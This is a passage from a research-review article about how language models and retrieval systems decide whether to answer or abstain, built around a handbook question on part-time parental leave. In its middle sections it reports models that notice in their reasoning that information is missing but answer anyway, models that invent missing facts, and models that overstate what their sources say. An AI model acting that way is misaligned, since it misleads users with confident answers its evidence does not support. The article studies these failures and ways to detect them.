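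When the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to as many as 4,096 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The 24% figure is therefore based on only two pairs of models, all now old, and on an automatic judge that agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

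Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of open models, Tülu 3, through each stage of its training. The early stages, which used example replies and human preferences, improved abstention on most types of question but worsened it on questions whose context lacks a key detail, the type closest to the question about part-time leave. Abstention fell in the final stage, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check.

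Models probably guess because this kind of training gives them the same incentive as the leaderboards. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), a study of problems with missing premises, points out that the training uses fully specified questions with checkable answers. The model therefore never sees a question on which declining would earn a reward. The study adds that retrieval doesn't fix this, because fetching more facts doesn't teach a model to notice when a question remains open.

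### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Some models notice in their reasoning that information is missing but still give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues saw doubts in the reasoning that were absent from the final replies. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* measured how often this happens. An automatic judge read the reasoning of two open models on questions with missing information and recorded whether they had noticed that it was missing. The table gives the outcomes per 100 questions.

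| Model | Did not notice | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 54.7 | 26.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 |

When they noticed a problem, both models answered more often than they abstained. But these answers made up only about a third of the first model's failures and two-fifths of the second's. In most failures, the judge found no sign that the model had noticed a problem.

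The researchers then instructed the models to check first whether they had all the information they needed. Abstention rose to 52.7% and 65.8%, and the share of questions on which a model noticed the problem but still answered fell to 3.8% and 7.0%. Accuracy on answerable questions dropped by about three percentage points. The instruction mostly stopped models from answering when they had noticed the problem, but it didn't help when they still failed to notice that information was missing.

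Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, argue that models' awareness that a question is unanswerable plays a larger role. They gave five open models mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, and explicitly invited them to reply "I don't know". On the harder of two problem sets, the models' abstention rates ranged from 17% to 54%. One problem asked for the result of an operation written ⊗ without defining it. When a model failed to abstain, it either invented the missing information or repeated the same reasoning until it reached its limit of 10,000 tokens.

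The researchers next interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model correctly abstained when interrupted. They also asked it to explain why the question was unanswerable, and it often could. These explanations are weaker evidence than the interruptions, because the researchers had told the model that the question had no answer, and it may have found the flaw only for that reason. The interruptions, however, gave the model several chances to abstain on each question. Liu and colleagues also found signs of the problem in the models' internal activity.

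Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (September 2026) repeated the comparison between reasoning and ordinary models on newer systems, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Falcon-H1, in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They warned the models that information might be missing and told them to abstain if it was. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining than at answering. In four of six pairs, the ordinary version was better at abstaining than at answering. The reasoning models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, and much of the rest may have been wasted.

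Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people, who recognized unanswerable ones more reliably than the reasoning models did. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models wrote free-form replies.

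All these newer systems have 32 billion parameters or fewer, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Reasoning also doesn't always make a model less likely to abstain. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions and its older o4-mini declined under 3%, though both are reasoning models. That was a closed-book test, but such a large difference suggests that what developers reward matters more than whether the model reasons.

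## Can a system check whether its evidence is enough before it answers?

Many models tend to guess because of how they were trained. A company that licenses a model usually can't retrain it but can add checks around it. A RAG system can stop after retrieval, before writing or after writing. The table shows what information each check can use and how it might fail on the question about part-time leave.

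| Point | What goes in | What the system decides | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After retrieval | The question and each passage's match score | Whether any passage is close enough to the topic | The full-time rule matches well, so the question goes through |
| Before writing | The question and the passages themselves | Whether the passages together answer the question | The check takes the full-time rule for an answer, or blocks a question that the handbook does answer |
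| After writing | The question, the passages and a draft reply | Whether the passages support each claim in the draft | "You get 16 weeks" passes because the wording matches a rule that covers only full-time staff |

Checking the evidence before writing an answer takes less computation, because the system doesn't write an answer it would then discard, but checking afterward lets it examine the answer's actual claims.

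### Telling the model to use only the documents

The simplest check is to instruct the model that writes the answer to judge whether its evidence is enough. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tested a one-sentence instruction of this kind on 30 cases, each with a three-part question and reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. The instruction told the model to answer only from the material and to say so when the material didn't cover a part. With the instruction added, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from making unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts to 0%, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 90% to 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts that the material did cover, while Haiku withheld none.

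Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. For example, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model answered with an unqualified no. A handbook assistant would make the same error if it turned "most part-time staff qualify" into "part-time staff qualify". An automatic judge found added or strengthened claims in 2% of Haiku's answers on covered parts and 8% of Llama's, but a stronger judge put the figures at 17% and 19%. The test is small, and one person wrote all of it.

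The instruction worked much less well in other tests. The results seem to depend on how closely the passages resemble an answer. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), three models received five irrelevant documents with each question and recognized that the evidence was missing in 94% to over 99% of cases. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, instead used passages that were on topic but lacked a needed fact. They told 12 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of these questions, and some declined up to 30% of the questions they could have answered. Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models, including the leading ones of 2025, and found that refusal accuracy fell below 50% on tasks with several documents, and that neither larger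 models nor longer reasoning improved it.

The part-time question is closer to the harder tests because the full-time rule looks so much like an answer to it. An employer should still include the sentence because it is easy to add, but shouldn't assume it works.

### Missing evidence and misleading evidence

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared how the instruction works when evidence is missing and when it is wrong. He took 1,000 questions from two standard collections, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and gave three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) five passages at a time under four conditions:

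- Supportive: all five slots held passages that contained or led to the answer.
- Degraded: three slots held such passages, and two held related passages without the answer.
- Missing: all five passages were related but lacked the answer.
- Misleading: one passage supported a wrong answer, and the other four lacked any answer.

Software made misleading passages by replacing the correct answer with something of the same kind. For example, one passage named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, and the edited version named Anne Archer. The replacement worked cleanly for 532 of the questions.

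Setiawan also compared five policies. Three were prompts: one didn't mention abstaining, one told the model to abstain if the context was insufficient, and one told it to reason about sufficiency first. The other two policies also asked the model to answer from memory. One abstained if a confident answer from memory differed from the answer based on the passages. The other used a separate program to test whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. The table shows how often the models answered, averaged over the three models and two collections.

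| Policy | Answered, evidence missing | Answered, evidence misleading | Answered, evidence supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if context is insufficient | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Compare with answer from memory | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Test passages against answer from memory | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% |

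With the plain instruction, no model answered more than 1% of the questions in either collection when evidence was missing. When the evidence was misleading, the models answered between 13.6% and 74.3% of the questions, and 63% of the answers repeated the planted error. Reasoning about whether the evidence was sufficient barely helped.

Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, but a careful person who saw only those five passages would often have given the same wrong answer. The answer is supported but false, like the 16 weeks in an outdated handbook. A check that looks only at the passages cannot catch this kind of error, however good the model is, so someone has to keep the handbook up to date.

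The comparisons with memory reduced the number of misled answers, but largely by making the systems decline far more often. One comparison discarded half the answers the model had got right under the plain instruction. These comparisons would help even less with a company handbook, because the model has no memory of that company's rules to compare with it.

The near-perfect results on missing evidence also need some caution, because the models did so badly in the test by Chen and colleagues. Setiawan required every reply to include a field marked "answer" or "abstain", so abstaining was an explicit option even under the first policy. His missing condition also removed all the needed passages, while many questions in the other test came with part of the evidence.

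### Why a good match is not enough

The search step scores how closely each passage matches the question, so a system can decline when every score is low. This works for questions on unrelated topics, such as an employee asking the handbook assistant about the rules of cricket. But the full-time rule would score highly for the part-time question, even though it doesn't answer it.

Chen and colleagues showed the difference with a crude score, the share of a question's words that appear in the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, questions that the passage answered scored higher than unrelated questions 99.3% of the time, but higher than unanswerable questions that people had written about the same passage only 57.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

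The presence of sources is an even weaker sign that an answer is correct. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examined wrong answers from two commercial systems on ordinary questions. CustomGPT.ai had cited sources for 98% of its wrong answers, and Google's Gemini had retrieved passages for all of its own.

A system therefore has to read the passages. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long documents with charts and other visual material, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 2 to 4 points lower with retrieved pages than with exactly the right pages when the search had found every page they needed. When the search missed a needed page, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Two older Gemini models lost 20 to 26 points even when they had every needed page, mostly because they cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. A check on whether the evidence is enough would not have caught those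 errors.

### The sufficient-context study

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) defines what a system should check for before it writes an answer. A question has sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in that context. The context has to settle the question, but the answer doesn't have to be true, and whoever judges the context doesn't have to know the answer in advance.

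The definition includes rules for difficult cases. A reader may combine up to four facts but may not invent a link between them. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", a passage saying that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless something in them resolves the contradiction. The handbook's rule for full-time staff is insufficient on its own to answer the part-time question, but would be sufficient with a second sentence granting part-time staff the same leave.

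To apply the label automatically, Joren and colleagues gave a language model the question, the context and written instructions. They tested this "autorater" on 115 difficult examples that people had labeled. Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled 93% of them correctly with one worked example in its instructions and 87% without it. FLAMe, a smaller model built for grading, labeled 88% correctly.

The published figures imply that Gemini wrongly passed about four of 53 insufficient examples and wrongly rejected about four of 62 sufficient ones. On the earlier batch of 100 handbook questions, a check with those error rates would score about 33 at L = 3, compared with 22.2 for the earlier imperfect check and 42 for the perfect one.

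The researchers then used the autorater to sort questions from three collections and examined how models handled each group. Adding retrieved passages made the models more accurate but less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. When the context was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison from the study in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Even with sufficient context, models that failed to answer correctly usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

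Models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses between two options. Others came from what the model had learned in training, either alone or combined with a passage. Some cases were autorater mistakes.

Because of these correct answers, Joren and colleagues didn't recommend abstaining whenever the context was insufficient. They combined the label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right:

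1. A smaller model, FLAMe, labels the context sufficient or insufficient.
2. The answering model gives its answer and a confidence score.
3. A simple statistical model (logistic regression), fitted to earlier questions, turns the label and the score into a single number that predicts whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system answers only if that number is on the right side of a threshold, which the operator can move to answer more questions or make fewer errors.

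At the same coverage, combining the label with confidence was usually more accurate than using confidence alone. The gain was over 10 percentage points for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions it was most confident about, and over 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. For Gemma on MuSiQue, a harder collection, adding the label did not improve accuracy.

This method is designed to produce true answers rather than supported ones, which suits general knowledge questions better than questions about a handbook. A model's high confidence in "eight weeks" could override a correct "insufficient" label, so an employer would probably do better to follow the label alone.

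### Newer results on the same check

Chen and colleagues ran the same sufficiency prompt on GPT-6 Luna, an inexpensive 2026 model. They tested it on pairs of cases that shared either the question or the passages, with enough evidence in only one of the two. GPT-6 Luna averaged 78.4% across six collections, where guessing gives 50%. With yes-or-no labels, this score is the average of its accuracy on the sufficient and the insufficient cases, so it can be compared with the 93% from 2024. The newer model probably did worse because the pairs were harder, not because it was a weaker judge. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54% with the same prompt.

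When researchers create a case with insufficient evidence by swapping in another passage, they can leave clues that have nothing to do with sufficiency. On HotpotQA, a score based only on word overlap picked the sufficient version 94.1% of the time. After the researchers added the same 20 passages to both versions, its accuracy fell to 51%. High accuracy on a constructed test may therefore be weak evidence that a system can judge sufficiency in a real handbook.

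Their own check, RINSE, adds up separate scores instead of asking a model for a verdict. The scores measure whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a small model's internal state resembles its state when evidence is sufficient. RINSE averaged 83.7% and took about 37 milliseconds per question. Its weakest result was 68.4% on SQuAD 2.0, where GPT-6 Luna scored 79.9%. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 resemble the one about part-time leave. On invented news stories, which no model could have memorized, RINSE scored 77.3% and GPT-6 Luna scored 67.6%. A handbook resembles both collections in some ways, so neither check is clearly the better choice for one.

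The researchers also used RINSE to block questions before they reached the 12 open models. The models then answered 51.1% of insufficient cases, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of sufficient cases, down from 86.1%. If 30 of every 100 questions lacked evidence, RINSE would prevent about four unsupported answers and five or six supported ones. That could be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences, but more than half of the unsupported answers would still get through.

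### Checking the draft claim by claim

A check after writing compares the draft with the passages. Suppose the assistant drafts this reply: "Full-time employees get 16 weeks after a year of service, and part-time employees get eight." A program splits the reply into two claims, and a second model checks each against the passages and labels it supported, contradicted or not found. If the full-time claim is supported and the part-time claim is not found, the system can keep the first and replace the second with a statement that it found no rule for part-time employees. A check before writing can't separate the two claims if it gives the whole question one label.

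*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that replies are split because correct material can hide a single error when a checker scores the whole reply at once. The splitting works fairly well. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers about veterinary medicine, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages that a program had split. The problems were mostly minor, though the meaning had shifted slightly in five passages. Models can also label the parts well. In *FineVerify* (2026), human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 of GPT-5-mini's judgments about whether retrieved evidence met a requirement of the question.

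Checkers make several typical mistakes. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that if a program leaves two facts joined in one claim, a checker may accept both on evidence for only one. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorized the errors of a small checker with a billion parameters. The checker treated shared wording as support, misread negations and dates, and failed to combine facts from different sentences. It also sometimes rejected a claim because the document didn't state every part of it outright.

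The reply "Employees get 16 weeks of paid parental leave after a year of service" would be hard for such a checker to judge. Nearly every word comes from the handbook, but the reply omits "full-time", which changes the meaning. People also find this strengthening error difficult to judge. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a person and the stronger judge agreed on only 22 of 30 parts, and most disagreements were about claims the answer might have added or strengthened.

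Facts spread over several passages cause another problem. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *SURE-RAG* that a system which scores each passage separately must then combine the scores. Taking the highest score can let one passage that looks supportive hide a missing link, while averaging can let irrelevant passages mask a clear contradiction. Their method uses the pattern of scores across all the passages. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 (1 is perfect, and the three labels count equally), compared with 0.65 for averaging and 0.73 for GPT-4o as a judge. But on a collection of more natural hallucinations, it scored only 0.33 at spotting unsafe answers, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. A checker trained on artificial gaps may not recognize the errors that models actually make.

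A claim checker can also penalize a correct abstention. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, RAGAS, a widely used tool that measures how much of a reply the context supports, counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported. No passage in the handbook will confirm that the handbook lacks a rule for part-timers, so the system has to treat statements that information is missing differently from other claims.

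### Passages that narrow the answer without settling it

Suppose the handbook says that part-time staff get "a reduced period" of parental leave. This rules out 16 weeks without giving a number. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) found that such partial evidence can make models guess more than they do when the passage has no answer at all.

Each question was about which disease a drug treats or which disease makes it unsafe, and the answer choices were five diseases and "Not enough information to tell". Some passages named the right disease, some named only the broader family it belongs to, and others mentioned neither. For the antibiotic moxifloxacin, the listed answer was *Klebsiella* pneumonia, but the passage said only "pneumonia". All five models tested picked a specific bacterial pneumonia instead of abstaining.

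The main comparison covered 481 questions and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models abstained more often when given a passage that mentioned neither the disease nor its family than when given no passage, by 28.5 percentage points. The increase was only 14.7 points when the passage named the family, and about half of the additional answers were wrong. When the models answered, they were right 84% to 95% of the time if the passage named the disease and 45% to 59% if it named only the family.

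These groups contained different questions, so the researchers also edited the passages for 130 questions. One version replaced the disease with its family, and the other deleted the sentence. Models abstained 17.4 points less often with the family name than with the sentence deleted. The gap was in the same direction, at 27.7 points, for questions about which species eat or pollinate which others. The effect varied by model, and Qwen2.5 7B showed almost none in the main comparison.

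A larger model with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate on these passages, and confidence scores poorly separated right answers from wrong ones. Rayeed and colleagues also told the models not to answer when the passage named only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on those passages, but also by 9.1 points on passages that named the disease.

The list of options probably made the problem look worse. On 120 questions without a list, no model named the exact disease when the passage gave only its family, and 17.5% to 45% of the answers named the family. The answer "It treats pneumonia" is vague but supported. The assistant should likewise be able to say that part-time staff get shorter leave but that it found no exact figure.

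A system may also be able to look up the details elsewhere. The researchers used a medical catalogue that lists the diseases in each family. Given the right family, the list contained the answer 98.5% of the time. But drug articles mention many diseases, and when a model had to pick the family from the article, the list contained the answer only 30% of the time. The complete procedure found a correct disease in 26.8% of cases. An employer's assistant would have an easier task if a separate pay table listed leave by contract type, because it would only have to choose the right table.

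### Conflicting documents and conflicts with memory

If one chapter grants 16 weeks and an appendix grants 14, each figure has a passage to support it. A claim checker that stops at the first supporting passage will accept either. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models relied on one source without comparing it with the others, though Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and abstained.

When two documents conflict, answering may be better than abstaining, because one document may have replaced the other. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built on simulated company documents, includes questions that require a system to identify which of two near-identical documents is current. A handbook assistant could do this if each passage came with a date. If the dates don't resolve the conflict, it should report both figures. Methods for handling conflict are improving but still fail often.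 *EvidentialRAG* (2026) raised the share of conflicts resolved from 35.2% to 51.2% on a set of ambiguous questions, and it lowered hallucination from 45.3% to an estimated 34.8%.

Passages can also conflict with what the model remembers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust or Abstain?* that most methods only choose which of the two to believe and overlook the possibility that both are wrong. They had four small models answer about 69,000 questions each, once from memory and once from a supplied passage, and recorded which answers were correct. They used these records to train two small predictors, one for each kind of answer, that estimate from the model's internal activity how likely the answer is to be right. The system, called SABER, returns the answer with the higher estimate, or abstains if both estimates are below 50%.

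With Llama 3.1 8B, SABER answered 65% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The same model, given a passage and allowed to say "I don't know", answered 72.9% and got 36.4% of those wrong. The best of the more elaborate prompts answered 59.8% and got 28.8% wrong, so SABER answered more questions with fewer errors than that prompt did.

SABER had an advantage over the prompts because its predictors learned from thousands of questions with known answers from the same collections. It also needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies that sell models as an online service usually don't provide. A handbook assistant should follow the document even when it conflicts with the model's memory. The conflict might justify a warning that the company's figure is unusual, but the assistant shouldn't replace that figure with a more typical one.

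### Searching again when there is nothing to find

A system that finds its evidence insufficient can search again instead of declining, which helps if the first search missed a relevant passage. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when no answer exists. Half of their 1,188 questions were answerable. The others asked about the unknown future, rested on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or left out something essential, such as which Georgia the person meant.

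Researchers tested nine models with and without a search tool. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall. The average for the other eight dropped only from about 53% to 50%, so for most models search helped much more than it hurt. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search more times, its accuracy on answerable questions leveled off after about seven searches, while its abstention kept getting worse.

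Documents mostly record what people know and seldom mention what is unknown. Xie and colleagues found that only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. Six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the retrieved documents indicated this, but less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since an obviously unanswerable question is more likely to have documents that say so.

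A handbook has the same bias, because it lists the leave that employees get but rarely the cases it leaves open. The personnel office could add a line such as "This handbook does not set parental leave for part-time staff; please ask us," which would give the system text to support its answer. The researchers tried something similar by adding ten artificial documents per question, but correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search step often ranked other documents higher. Changes to the instructions had a larger effect. Examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 63.4% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about two points.

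Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect abstention. GPT-4o-mini's abstention got worse after a series of answerable questions and stayed stable after a series of unanswerable ones. An employee who has received several good answers about holidays and sick pay may therefore be more likely to get an invented answer about part-time leave.

Many of the questions in this study were unanswerable, but a rule on part-time leave might exist in a document that the first search missed. The assistant should therefore search again with other words, such as "reduced hours", before it declines. The employer can limit the assistant to two or three searches, after which it says what it looked for and refers the employee to the personnel office.

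## Can a model's confidence tell it when to decline?

A system can measure how confident the model is in its own answer and decline when that confidence is low, instead of checking whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. This works fairly well on closed-book questions, where an answer the model is unsure of is often wrong. It is riskier for a handbook assistant, because the model can be confident in "eight weeks" when no rule supports it.

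### Signals inside the model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a pathway inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that, by default, pushes the model to reply that it lacks enough information. When a question mentions someone the model has learned about, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, recognition of the name suppresses that pathway and the model answers. When researchers asked about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, nothing suppressed the pathway and the model declined. When they activated the internal features for a known answer, the model replied fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

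The same error can happen without any interference. If the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the recognition may suppress the pathway, and the model then invents an answer. A handbook assistant might make a similar mistake about parental leave because the subject is familiar, but this is a guess, since these examples were about names and came without documents. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

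*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on document questions from SQuAD 2.0, on MuSiQue questions with a supporting document removed, and on general questions without definite answers. Before a model writes its first word, it scores every word it could write. The study calculated a margin by taking the highest score among words that begin an answer, such as "According", and subtracting the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "Insufficient". A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

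The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions. It distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the models contained a usable signal. Even so, they leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

The researchers then traced the margin to about 5% of each model's components. Those that push toward answering tend to act in the earlier layers, while those that push toward abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold made the models more cautious, but not much better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The share of unanswerable questions that the models would answer fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions that they would decline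 rose from 32% to 41.5%.

A small classifier trained on these components made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and wrongly declined only 12.7% of answerable questions. The same classifier trained on other, randomly chosen components scored 69%, so the choice of components matters. But an existing detector that reads more of the model's activity scored 79%, so the signal is probably not confined to this circuit. Like SABER, the classifier and the detector need labeled examples and access to the model's internal activity.

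### From low confidence to abstention

Low confidence might accompany a model's abstentions without causing them. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this with 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten as multiple choice with four options. The researchers first required each model to pick an answer and recorded the probability it gave to its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

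GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty or their wording and topic did. When that confidence was about 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

To test whether confidence affects whether a model abstains, the researchers changed the confidence of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its internal activity over 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and subtracted the average for 25 it had answered with low confidence. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any change, 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed about two-thirds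 of the effect to the change in confidence and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

This is good evidence that something close to confidence drives abstention, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the model's best option and the abstain option, so the activity they added partly represented a tendency not to abstain. This makes it less surprising that adding it reduced abstention.

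The experiment also shows that a model's confidence can control when it abstains without reliably indicating which answers are wrong. From the lowest-confidence setting to the highest, the share of questions the model answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while the accuracy of those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. That is about 30 more correct answers and 29 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so at the lowest setting the model was withholding right and wrong answers in nearly equal numbers.

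### Token probabilities

The least compute-intensive way to measure confidence is to use the probability a model gives each token as it writes. A system can average these probabilities over the answer and decline if the result is too low. For example, if the model gives "eight" a probability of 0.64 and "weeks" a probability of 1, their geometric mean is the square root of 0.64 × 1, or 0.8.

This takes no extra model calls, but some services don't disclose the probabilities. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) could use them for an open Llama model but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

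Raw probabilities are often too extreme. Kumaran and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant, 4.1, on a separate set of questions. If two options have scores of 8.2 and 0, the first has a raw probability of 99.97%. Dividing by 4.1 gives scores of 2 and 0, and a probability of 88%. The correction makes the probabilities more realistic, but it doesn't make the model better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

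A more serious weakness is that token probabilities measure how expected the words are. "Weeks" is almost certain to follow "eight", whether or not the number is right. A false statement that many people repeat can also have a high probability. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) compared several measures on three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Average token probability had an AUC of 0.77 to 0.81 on trivia questions but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. It is similarly natural to assume that someone who works half the hours gets half the leave, so "eight weeks" might well get a high probability.

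### Confidence stated in words

A system can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, which works with any model. This takes no extra call if the model gives a number along with its answer, and one extra call if it judges the finished answer separately.

The confidence scores that models give tend to be too high, as the test by Muhamed and colleagues showed. Kumaran and colleagues asked four models to rate their confidence in their own answers on a ten-level scale, and the ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the ratings helped predict when the models would abstain, so they carried some information that the probabilities lacked.

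Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tried to get more useful numbers by having the model rate the information behind an answer. The method takes three calls:

1. The model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer the question.
2. It rates its confidence in each piece from 0 to 1.
3. If the average rating reaches a threshold, the model answers using the pieces that passed. Otherwise the system abstains.

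Şenol tested this on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA with 11 models, including GPT-5.5. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 only reduced coverage from 94.5% to 93.7%, because few average ratings were in that range. At 0.9, coverage was 87.6%, and there were 8.9 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 13.1 with ordinary step-by-step prompting. But correct answers also fell, from 86.9 to about 79, so the method improves the overall score only if the error penalty L is above about 2.

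Averaging can also hide a low rating for the one piece of information that matters most. For the question about part-time leave, the model might rate the full-time allowance 1, the fact that the employee works part-time 1 and the part-time rule 0.7. The average is 0.9, so the system would answer. Şenol also tested a version that averages only the pieces the model labels as critical, which would help here if the model labeled them well. Its results on TruthfulQA were about the same.

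### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time it is asked. A system can therefore ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and decline if the answers disagree. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues used is a simple version with two answers.

With more answers, the system needs to recognize when different words mean the same thing. A second model can put "eight weeks" and "8 weeks of leave" in one group and "ten weeks" in another. The system then calculates the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

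semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If three of five answers are eight weeks, one is ten and one is 16, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is about 0.95. If all five agree, it is 0. This method takes much more computation than the others because it generates several answers per question and then compares their meanings. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, generated ten answers per question.

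On closed-book questions, the extra computation can be worthwhile. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared ways of choosing which answers to withhold, using three models and three sets of factual questions. When they withheld answers with high semantic entropy, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong. When they used average token probability to withhold the same number, 59% were wrong.

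Now suppose the handbook assistant answers the part-time question five times:

- "Eight weeks."
- "Part-time staff get 8 weeks."
- "You get eight weeks, which is half the full-time allowance."
- "Eight weeks after a year of service."
- "Paid leave for part-time employees is 8 weeks."

All five answers belong to one group, so the entropy is 0 and the system treats the answer as highly reliable. But they all come from the same model reading the same passage, and they rest on the same unsupported assumption. Their agreement mostly shows that the model would give the same answer again, whereas five employees who had each found a part-time rule would be good evidence that the rule exists.

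Results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this problem is common. In their tests on unanswerable questions, including SQuAD 2.0 and the MuSiQue questions with a document removed, semantic entropy had an average AUC of only 0.53. The comparison is somewhat unfair because semantic entropy was designed to detect wrong answers rather than missing evidence, but a handbook assistant has to detect missing evidence.

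### A threshold with a guarantee

All these methods produce a score, and someone has to decide how low it can be before the system declines. An employer that picks a threshold because it seems sensible would not know how many errors to expect. With statistical methods, it can choose a threshold that limits the error rate.

The employer first collects a calibration set of questions whose right responses it already knows. It runs the assistant on all of them and records each confidence score and whether the answer was right. It also chooses a target error rate, say 5% of the answers given. For each possible threshold, it then counts how many questions the assistant would have answered and how many of those answers were wrong.

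The observed error rate in a small sample can be low by luck, so the employer calculates an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results. The employer then picks the threshold that lets the system answer the most questions while keeping this bound at or below the target.

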